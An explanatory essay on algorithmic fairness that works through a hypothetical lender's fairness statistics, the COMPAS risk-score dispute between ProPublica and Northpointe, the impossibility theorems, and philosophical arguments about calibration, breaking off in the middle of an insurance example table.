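# The Debate over Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning: An Introduction

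## What does a predictive model do, and how could it be unfair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when predictive models treat people unfairly and what to do about it. Banks use such models to help decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applicants, and courts use them when deciding who waits for trial in jail. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers all write on the subject, but their vocabularies do not match well. Psychometricians, who design and study tests, have asked since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly for everyone, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The present debate took off in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to score defendants.

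According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, people in the field are asking when the use of a model is fair in the ordinary, not technical, sense of the word. People disagree about that ordinary sense, so they also disagree about when a model's use is fair. The entry also separates models that help to allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans and parole, from models that supply information or carry out a task, such as search engines, translation services and the face recognition that unlocks a phone. Both kinds can be unfair, but the subject here is allocation, which has produced most of the argument.

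### From past cases to a score

Suppose a lender has several years of loan records showing each borrower's income, debts and credit history at the time of application, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that link the application details to repayment. It produces a model, which is a rule that takes a new applicant's details and returns a risk score. The score estimates how likely that person is to default, or fail to repay.

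*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness, compares the ideal score to a lookup table. For every combination of details, the table would show how often people with exactly those details default. No lender has enough past borrowers to fill in every row, so the algorithm has to approximate the table.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter by the same three authors, distinguishes this kind of prediction from software that applies handwritten rules and from models that imitate past human judgements, as when a program grades essays the way teachers did. Somebody has to choose the outcome that a predictive model predicts. Loan default is a fairly natural choice for a lender. A college that predicts applicants' future grades has picked one of several things it wants from a student, probably because grades are easy to obtain.

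A score describes a group of similar people, even when it is assigned to one person. The textbook's example is an insurer who quotes a high price to the owner of a bright red sports car because cars like that have more accidents. The owner objects that he or she is an excellent driver. The insurer could fit a recording device to the car and lower the price, but it would still be comparing the owner with other drivers, in this case careful ones. Similarly, if a score of 60% is accurate, 60 of every 100 people with that score default, but a lender can't tell from the score which 60 will.

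### From a score to a decision

A lender uses a model's scores to make decisions by setting a threshold, the score above which it refuses the loan. Where to set it depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a default costs the lender twice what it earns on a repaid loan, lending breaks even at a one-in-three chance of default, and a lender seeking profit should refuse anyone above that. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even point falls to one in ten. Changing the threshold changes who gets a loan, even though the model stays the same. In the United States, lenders commonly use a FICO credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, put the default rate corresponding to that cutoff at 18%.

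A person can object to a prediction without objecting to the decision based on it, or the reverse. Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022) separate three stages (the score, the classification as high or low risk, and the decision) because two critics may agree that a lender's scores are accurate and still disagree about whom it should refuse. Scholars disagree about how far to separate prediction from decision. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that a predictive algorithm can be perfectly fair even when people use its predictions for nefarious purposes. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) defends nearly the opposite view, that fairness belongs more properly to the prediction and the decision rule taken together.

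The range of possible decisions is also a choice. In most of the literature, a lender can only grant or refuse a loan. Mitchell and colleagues note that a real lender could also offer a longer loan at lower interest. Comparing refusals between groups will not reveal that option.

### A lender and two groups

A hypothetical lender scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. For simplicity, its model gives only two scores, high (a 60% chance of default) and low (a 20% chance). The lender rejects every applicant with a high score and lends to every applicant with a low score, regardless of group. The groups might be two ethnic groups, or men and women, but they must differ in a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or morality restricts decisions.

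| | A: would default | A: would repay | A: total | B: would default | B: would repay | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score (refused) | 450 | 300 | 750 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Low score (gets the loan) | 50 | 200 | 250 | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The table's row for refused applicants is hypothetical. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could not split the 750 into 450 and 300. For now, we will assume that these figures are known.

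The people in each group fall into four categories. A "positive" is a person whom the model flags as likely to have the outcome. The outcome here is default, so being a positive is bad for the applicant. In hiring, the positive is usually the person who gets the job, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. In group A, the lender refuses 450 true positives, who would have defaulted, and 300 false positives, who would have repaid. It lends to 50 false negatives, who default, and 200 true negatives, who repay.

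Nearly all the statistics in the debate come from dividing the number in one of these boxes by a total, and the choice of total matters a lot.

The base rate is the share of all people in a group who actually have the outcome. It is 50% in group A (500 of 1,000) and 30% in group B (300 of 1,000). The refusal rate is 75% in A and 25% in B. A lender that refused the same share of both groups would satisfy demographic parity.

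Of the 500 people in group A who would repay, the lender refuses 300, a false positive rate of 60%. In group B, it refuses 100 of the 700 who would repay, or 14%. The false positive rate is a share of the people who do not have the outcome, here those who would repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mistakenly words it as a share of the people refused. That error would hide the gap between the groups, because 300 of the 750 refusals in group A and 100 of the 250 in group B are mistakes, which is 40% in both.

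The false negative rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender fails to flag. It is 10% in group A (50 of 500) and 50% in group B (150 of 300). Both kinds of error therefore favour group B, because its good borrowers are seldom refused a loan and half of its bad ones get one. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate each to be the same in every group, and this lender meets neither condition.

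Finally, we can group people by the lender's decision. Among those it refused, 450 of 750 people in group A and 150 of 250 in group B would have defaulted, which is 60% in each group. This equality is called predictive parity, which means that flagged people have the outcome equally often in every group. The scores also have calibration within groups, because in each group 60% of people given a score of 60% default, and 20% of people given a score of 20% do.

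| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |
| Refused applicants who would default | 60% | 60% |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest distinguishing error rates from predictive parity by whose point of view each fits. Error rates fit the applicant's point of view, because an applicant who would repay wants to know how likely such applicants are to get a loan. Predictive parity fits the lender's point of view, because the lender knows the score but not the outcome when deciding.

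Unlike calibration, error rates also depend on the threshold. If the lender moved its threshold above 60%, it would refuse nobody. The false positive rate would be zero in both groups and the false negative rate 100% in both, so equalized odds would hold, but there would be 800 defaults. The calibration of the scores would not change. Anyone who calls the model unfair because of its error rates is therefore judging the model together with the lender's choice of threshold.

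### Which gap is unfair?

An applicant from group A who would have repaid will point to 60% against 14%. The lender will point to the bottom row and say that it treats applicants with the same score the same way, whichever group they belong to. Someone else will consider 75% against 25% unfair whatever the explanation, and another person will ask why half of group A would default.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained eight fairness measures to 18 people with no background in AI, asked each to choose a top three for a credit-rating model, and then had them negotiate in teams. They included negotiation because earlier studies had found that people's preferences differed. In one study of loans, data scientists preferred measures that compare groups, while domain experts cared mainly about how individuals fared.

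Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models for two racial groups. When participants had no reason to think that detection was harder in one group, they preferred a model with equal accuracy in both. When models built separately for each group had differed in accuracy, participants often rated a model that kept the difference as fairer, but they were less accepting of the difference if it seemed to come from unbalanced data. The participants were recruited from a university engineering department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and online data-science groups, so they are a poor guide to the general public. Still, their answers suggest that many people care about the cause of a gap as well as its size. Specialists have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness over the past decade,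 and Procaccia and de Raaij report no convergence on a right one.

Every gap in the table supports a comparative complaint, that one person or group fares worse than another. A non-comparative complaint is that a person fares worse than he or she ought to, whatever happens to anyone else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice illustrates it with the example of sharing a pie. John's rightful slice depends on how many others have a claim, unless somebody has already promised him the whole pie.

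The lender refuses 400 people who would have repaid, 300 in group A and 100 in group B. Each of them has an equally good complaint about being refused. Those in group A can also complain that the lender refuses good borrowers in their group at about four times the rate in group B. The two complaints can conflict. If the lender refused everybody, it would treat both groups the same, but 1,200 people who would have repaid would go without a loan.

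Some non-comparative complaints have little to do with rates. An applicant may know of a mistake in her credit file but have nobody to tell because the process is automated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a model learns from records in which, by chance, every borrower named Jamila defaulted. A new applicant named Jamila who is a good risk then gets a bad score, and equal error rates would hardly console her. Some philosophers would call her complaint one of justice and keep the word "fairness" for comparisons, but the choice of word matters little.

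Researchers usually assess fairness by comparing groups defined by traits such as race or sex, rather than handedness. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a further chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the difference lies in how widely a trait limits people's opportunities. A single employer who turns away left-handed people is merely being arbitrary. Left-handedness would begin to resemble race or sex, which have organised whole societies, if it shut people out of jobs, schools, credit and housing all at once.

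The main positions disagree about which comparison matters. People who put calibration first think a score should mean the same thing for every group, and by that standard this lender has done nothing wrong. Supporters of equalized odds want error rates to be equal across groups, so they object to the difference between 60% and 14%. Demographic parity requires equal refusal rates, even where base rates differ. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision get similar results, whatever their group, so someone has to decide what those respects are. Some critics think all these positions are wrong to focus on the model. They think we should first judge the fairness of the lending institutions and of the conditions that left group A with a 50% default rate.

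## Why did both sides of the COMPAS dispute have figures to support them?

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. The dispute began on 23 May 2016, when ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* accused the software of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, rejected the accusation. Both sides took their main figures from the same records.

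### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

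A defendant counted as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations, missed court dates and crimes that never led to an arrest did not count.

Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. It then compared the flags with what happened to 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

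COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 44.8%. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, as 47.7% of those who reoffended had low scores, compared with 28.0% of the Black defendants who reoffended. COMPAS's errors therefore tended to overstate the risk of reoffending for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

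The reporters also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in several respects. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex, age group and criminal history who had the same record of reoffending afterwards.

### Northpointe's reply and its allies

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, summarises its defence in *Response to ProPublica*. Its main complaint was that ProPublica had used statistics that ignored the different base rates of Black and white defendants. The company looked instead at how many of the people COMPAS flagged had reoffended. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore read a flag in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

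In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp took Northpointe's side in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalysed ProPublica's records for 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high scores. The researchers also checked how well COMPAS ranked people within each race. In random pairs of one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants.

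Flores and colleagues faulted ProPublica for studying people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed the scale for people on probation or parole. That is a fair complaint, but mostly against Broward County, which was using the scores before trial. They also objected to lumping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica answered that when it counted only high scores, the gap widened, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Flores and colleagues had a stronger case against ProPublica's finding that a high score signalled a smaller increase in risk for Black defendants than for white ones, because that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

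They also worried that a mistaken charge of racial bias could stall efforts to reduce the American prison population. They thought good risk scores could help those efforts, though they did not endorse COMPAS itself or the use of any risk score in sentencing.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica accepted that a group with more arrests would have more people flagged, but called this "not the whole story". Judges use the scores, while defendants suffer the consequences of mistakes. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. This is the distinction Mitchell and colleagues draw between predictive parity and error rates.

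ProPublica's other arguments were weaker. It pointed out that COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. But the hypothetical lender from the previous section shows the same pattern, even though its scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. It refuses 75% of group A, where 50% would default, and 25% of group B, where 30% would. We should expect a single threshold to flag too many people in one group and too few in the other when it falls between the two groups' typical scores.

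Comparing people with the same record of reoffending doesn't necessarily remove the effect of base rates either, although the reporters said their regression had dealt with base rates in this way. In the lender example, people in group A who would default have an average score of 56% (450 people at 60% and 50 at 20%), while those in group B average 40%. This leaves a gap of 16 points among defaulters, even though the scores are calibrated. The two regressions repeat the original disagreement in a more complicated form. Flores and colleagues had found that reoffending hardly differed by race among people with the same score, while ProPublica found that scores did differ by race among people with the same record of reoffending.

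ProPublica's answer to Northpointe mistakenly describes 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS misclassified, when they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged as higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the gap on that measure is small and runs in the opposite direction.

### An error in the data

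Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) reported a mistake in ProPublica's data in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. The reporters dropped such people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both reanalysed the data without noticing the mistake.

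| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had counted those correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged almost the same share of the 998 extra reoffenders as of the others.

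The correction weakens Northpointe's figures more. Among flagged defendants, the difference between the races' reoffending rates grows from four percentage points to six. Black defendants still reoffended more often, so the correction doesn't support the idea that a flag exaggerated their risk compared with white defendants'. But only 52% of flagged defendants across all races reoffended, which is a poor basis for keeping anybody in jail.

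### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' statistics are tied together by one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. PPV is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so predictive parity means equal PPV across groups.

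You can get the equation by counting. In group A, 500 people would default, and the lender refuses 90% of them (1 − FNR), which makes 450 correct refusals. PPV is 60%, so there are 40 mistaken refusals for every 60 correct ones, or 300 in all. These 300 are among the 500 people in group A who would repay, so the false positive rate is 60%. The equation gives the same result, 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. For group B, it gives 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/7, or 14%, as in the lender's table.

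Suppose that PPV and FNR are the same in two groups. Then only p / (1 − p), the odds of the outcome, can differ on the right-hand side. If the base rates differ, so do the odds, and so must the false positive rates. The lender's odds are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so the false positive rate in group A would have to be 7/3 (about 2.3) times the rate in group B. The lender could keep PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates instead, but then the false negative rates would differ.

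There are a few exceptions. All three statistics can be equal across groups if the flags are never wrong or always wrong. A rule that flags nobody also has equal error rates, and it has no PPV to compare. These exceptions are of little practical use to a court that has to predict crimes from a questionnaire and a criminal record.

The equation also shows how much of ProPublica's gap came from base rates. In the published data, the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. If PPV and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would also have been 1.6 times as high. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. The difference in base rates made some gap in error rates unavoidable for any tool with predictive parity, but the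 size of the gap also depended on the share of reoffenders flagged in each group.

Chouldechova found that error rates differed by race across the whole range of COMPAS cutoffs, so moving the cutoff does not remove the disparity. Predictive parity held roughly for every cutoff of 4 or higher. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she also tried giving up predictive parity, reinterpreting the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Under this version, 69% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A flag then implied a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race, which Northpointe had been trying to avoid.

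### The conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's equation is about flags, so it depends on a threshold. A related theorem, from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), applies to the scores before anyone sets a threshold. It involves three conditions: scores are calibrated within groups, the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not have the outcome is also the same in each group. The two conditions about averages play the role of equal error rates because they prevent a model from giving systematically worse scores to the good borrowers of one group than to those of another.

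When the base rates differ, no set of scores can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly. The proof is short.

If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. In group A, 750 people have a score of 60% and 250 have a score of 20%, which adds up to 500 expected defaults among 1,000 people, and 500 is how many would default. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. People with the outcome make up a share p of the group and everyone else makes up 1 − p, so the group's average score is p × y + (1 − p) × x. Since this must equal the base rate,

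p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups but p is not. The odds p / (1 − p) then differ between the groups, and the equation can hold for both only if 1 − y is zero, which makes x zero as well. Everyone who has the outcome then gets a score of 100% and everyone who does not gets 0%, which is perfect prediction.

For the lender, y is 56% and x is 44% in group A, while y is 40% and x is about 26% in group B. Both pairs satisfy the equation. If the lender raised y to 56% in group B and kept its scores calibrated, x in group B would have to fall to 19%, which would widen the gap between people who would repay in the two groups.

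Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the three conditions need only hold approximately, which is all anyone needs in practice. In that case, either the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect, and both approximations become tighter as the tolerance shrinks. For example, suppose the lender's scores are calibrated and y is the same in both groups. To bring the two values of x within one percentage point of each other, the lender would have to give defaulters an average score of more than 98%.

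COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not percentages, so they cannot be calibrated in quite this sense. Chouldechova and others found that a given score corresponds to roughly the same reoffending rate in both races. The theorem applies once we replace each score with that rate.

### What the theorems do not show

These results make a gap in error rates inevitable only for people who insist on calibration or predictive parity, although ProPublica ran a headline calling bias in risk scores mathematically inevitable. A court that cared only about equal error rates could have them. The theorems do not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending one. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some philosophers deny that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness at all, and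 if they are right, the conflict is between fairness and something else.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer human judges to software. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result holds however the scores are produced, and Chouldechova's equation holds for any yes-or-no decision. A judge who detains people on instinct has a false positive rate, a false negative rate and a PPV for each race, and the same equation connects them. These figures are harder to measure because the judge does not write down a score.

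Although some gap is unavoidable, a tool can still be criticized for predicting poorly. Better information about defendants would reduce both kinds of error in both groups, and perfect prediction, which COMPAS was far from achieving, would remove the conflict altogether.

ProPublica reported that officials in Broward County had not changed how they used the scores, either after its own findings or after the mathematical papers that followed.

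### The same argument fifty years earlier

Researchers who studied educational and employment tests had already debated most of these questions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that work back to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people began to ask whether standardised tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade.

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the company that runs the SAT, a college admissions test, proposed a definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members earn, and biased in their favour if it predicts higher ones. This is close to calibration. When she compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges, she found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades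 for Black students than they earned. Flores and colleagues applied a method derived from Cleary's to COMPAS, checking whether a given score went with the same reoffending rate in both races.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's standard and still select too few people from one group. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. ProPublica in effect applied Thorndike's criterion to reoffending when it complained that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than reoffended, and fewer white defendants than reoffended.

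In the same year, Richard Darlington put both definitions into a common mathematical form and proved that they conflict, except when the test predicts perfectly or when the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington noted that Thorndike's criterion fell midway between Cleary's and a third of his own, but he warned that a compromise might please no one. By 1976, other researchers had defined equal false negative rates, predictive parity and equalized odds under different names.

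Then the work mostly stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to there being many competing definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Several researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values, which statistics could not supply. Two of them, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, argued that people should instead weigh the benefits and harms of a selection policy directly, and count greater equality of opportunity among the benefits. In 2001 Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal false negative rates in 1973, considered the results disappointing, as her field had found no statistic that could settle whether a test was fair.

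### Can the conflict be softened?

The obvious way to relax calibration still requires perfect prediction. Suppose we require only that the gap between two groups' average scores match the gap between their base rates. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If x and y are the same in both groups, the gap in average scores is the gap in base rates multiplied by y − x. The two gaps match only if y − x is 1, which is perfect prediction.

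A much weaker condition, called Spanning, is compatible with equal error rates. It requires only that each group's base rate lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest score given to its members. The lender's scores of 20% and 60% lie on either side of both base rates, 30% and 50%. The lender could therefore redistribute those two scores to equalize error rates and still satisfy Spanning, provided some people in each group got each score. But Spanning rules out very little. A lender would violate it by giving everyone in group B a score above 30%, but could satisfy it with scores that were badly wrong for most people. Spanning makes sense as a minimum standard, but not as a substitute for calibration.

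The philosopher Fabian Beigang has suggested keeping the same measures but changing who is compared. We would match people in group A with people in group B who are similar in ways relevant to the outcome, and compare error rates and predictive parity among the matched people only. If the matching is good, the matched groups have the same base rate and the conflict disappears. But someone has to decide which characteristics to match on. If we match applicants on income, for example, the comparison no longer reflects the income gap between the groups, even if past discrimination caused it.

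In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the theorems' assumption that base rates stay the same whatever the decision-maker does. People often change their behaviour when they know how a rule will treat them. In Penn and Patty's scheme, the decision-maker first equalises error rates, partly by making some decisions at random, and then adjusts the rewards or penalties in each group until both groups behave alike. Once the base rates are equal, predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold.

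But the same decision may now have different consequences for different groups. A lender might have to offer group A a larger discount for a good rating than it offers group B. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, which many people accept, and show that equal consequences are also possible in some circumstances. They do not argue that any particular version is fair. The scheme also works only if people can control the outcome. A borrower who defaults because she lost her job would have defaulted under any schedule of discounts.

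Demographic parity runs into the same trouble as predictive parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) concludes that a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if base rates are equal or the model is in effect choosing at random. Suppose that the lender refused 80% of defaulters and 20% of people who would repay, in both groups. It would refuse 50% of group A and 38% of group B, because group A contains more defaulters. The two refusal rates would be equal only if the lender refused defaulters and good borrowers equally often, which is no better than choosing at random.

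Many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it requires no information about who really had the outcome. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on it. When base rates differ, demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. For example, if the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, calibrated scores have to average 50% and 30% too.

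The broadest extension is *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), which proves that no finite list of fairness measures is enough to certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. Many fairness measures compare the average of some quantity in two groups. However many averages you check, the groups can match on all of them and differ on another. For example, two groups can have the same average income and the same share of people in debt, yet differ in how many people are very rich. A longer list of well-chosen measures does reduce how large the remaining difference can be.

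This is true, but it matters less than it sounds, because the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some possible criterion, and most such differences have no moral importance. For example, if two groups of borrowers differ only in how many of them applied on a Tuesday, that difference violates some criterion, but there is no reason to care about it. A lender still has to decide which differences matter, and the test researchers had reached the same conclusion about tests by 1976.

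## Should a score mean the same thing for every group?

Calibration within groups has held up better in the philosophical debate than the other statistics from the COMPAS dispute. People often sum it up by saying that a score should mean the same thing whoever gets it.

The usual argument for giving a score the same meaning in every group is practical. Suppose 60% of the lender's high-scoring applicants in group B would default, but only 40% of those in group A. A loan officer who knows this has a good reason to check an applicant's group and to treat two people with the same score differently. If she doesn't know, she will refuse people in group A who are safer than the people she refuses in group B.

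COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. There is at least anecdotal evidence that some judges mentally lower women's scores to allow for this.

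### Coins and rooms

The practical argument gives a reason to want calibration, but there are also reasons to want equal error rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness could require. He describes a perfectly fair predictor and checks which criteria it violates. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.

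Everyone in his example gets a biased coin at random, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes to room A or room B, also at random. The predictor uses the chance on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

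Now suppose that each room holds 20 people, and that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Of those predicted heads, share who get heads | 75% | 60% |

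The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration, which is guaranteed because the labels are correct. The impossibility theorems don't explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because most people in room A have coins whose flips are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin with close to a 50% chance of heads.

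We can read the lender's table the same way. Heads stands for default, and 750 people in group A and 250 in group B get a coin marked 60%. Everyone else gets a coin marked 20%. A lender that refuses anyone whose coin is marked 60% will produce every figure in the table, including the false positive rates of 60% and 14%. If Hedden is right, the gaps between the groups don't show that the scores are unfair to anyone because of their group.

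Hedden assigns people to rooms at random, but chance would almost never produce such an uneven split of coins between two groups of 1,000. Something must explain why group A has three times as many bad coins, and it may well be an injustice. Hedden extends his argument to people who acquired their characteristics through an unfair process, but he still assigns them to rooms at random. A person's room also never affects their coin, whereas race can affect a person's income and debts. Hedden accepts that his case is unrealistic, but replies that one fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that fairness doesn't require that criterion. He adds that any injustice may lie in society or in how people use the predictions, and he allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness.

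Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that his case involves a different kind of prediction from those made about people. A coin's label describes that coin and could be checked by tossing it many times, but a defendant's score has to come from data about other people who resemble him, because nobody can release the same defendant over and over. They argue that scoring people this way conflicts with their claim to be treated as individuals, and that such predictions may therefore have to meet further conditions, perhaps including equalized odds. They are right that a fair prediction of one kind can't settle what fairness requires of the other kind.

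But we can easily change the example to meet the objection. Suppose a mint makes batches of identical coins and labels each batch by tossing a sample from it. The predictor now relies on data about other coins, yet it seems as fair as before because the coins in a batch are identical. Borrowers with the same score differ, and somebody has chosen which of their differences to leave out of the score.

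### Base rate tracking

*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart 2022) separates two requirements that calibration combines. People with a given score must have the outcome equally often in every group, and the score must match that frequency. If only half of the people with a score of 80% reoffend in every group, the score meets the first requirement but not the second. Hedden suspects that fairness requires only the first, and that the second is about accuracy. Stewart points out that people whose risk has been overstated may still have a complaint, though it would be non-comparative, since everyone with that score has the same complaint.

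The first requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose the lender relabels its 60% scores as 90% and leaves its 20% scores unchanged. In both groups, 60% of people with the high score still default, so the score means the same thing in each. But the average score is now 72.5% in group A and 37.5% in group B, a gap of 35 points, although the groups' base rates differ by only 20.

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion called base rate tracking that rules this out. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The lender's original scores satisfy it, because they average 50% and 30%. Eva's reasoning is that any difference in how a model treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that the reverse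 also holds, so it would be unfair to give women and men similar scores if women reoffended much less often.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes means ignoring differences in risk, as when an airport screens everyone's bags. This objection works better against a rule about decisions than against one about scores, because airport staff can screen everyone without believing all passengers are equally dangerous.

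In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that calibrated scores always satisfy base rate tracking, because the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. But scores can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. If the lender added ten points to every score, the averages would be 60% and 40%, and the gap between them would still match the gap in base rates, although every score would be wrong. Even this weaker criterion conflicts with equal error rates in all but the exceptional cases.

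Eva also denies that fairness requires calibration. In his example, an insurer scores drivers by credit rating alone, and the four kinds of driver are equally common.

| Driver | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
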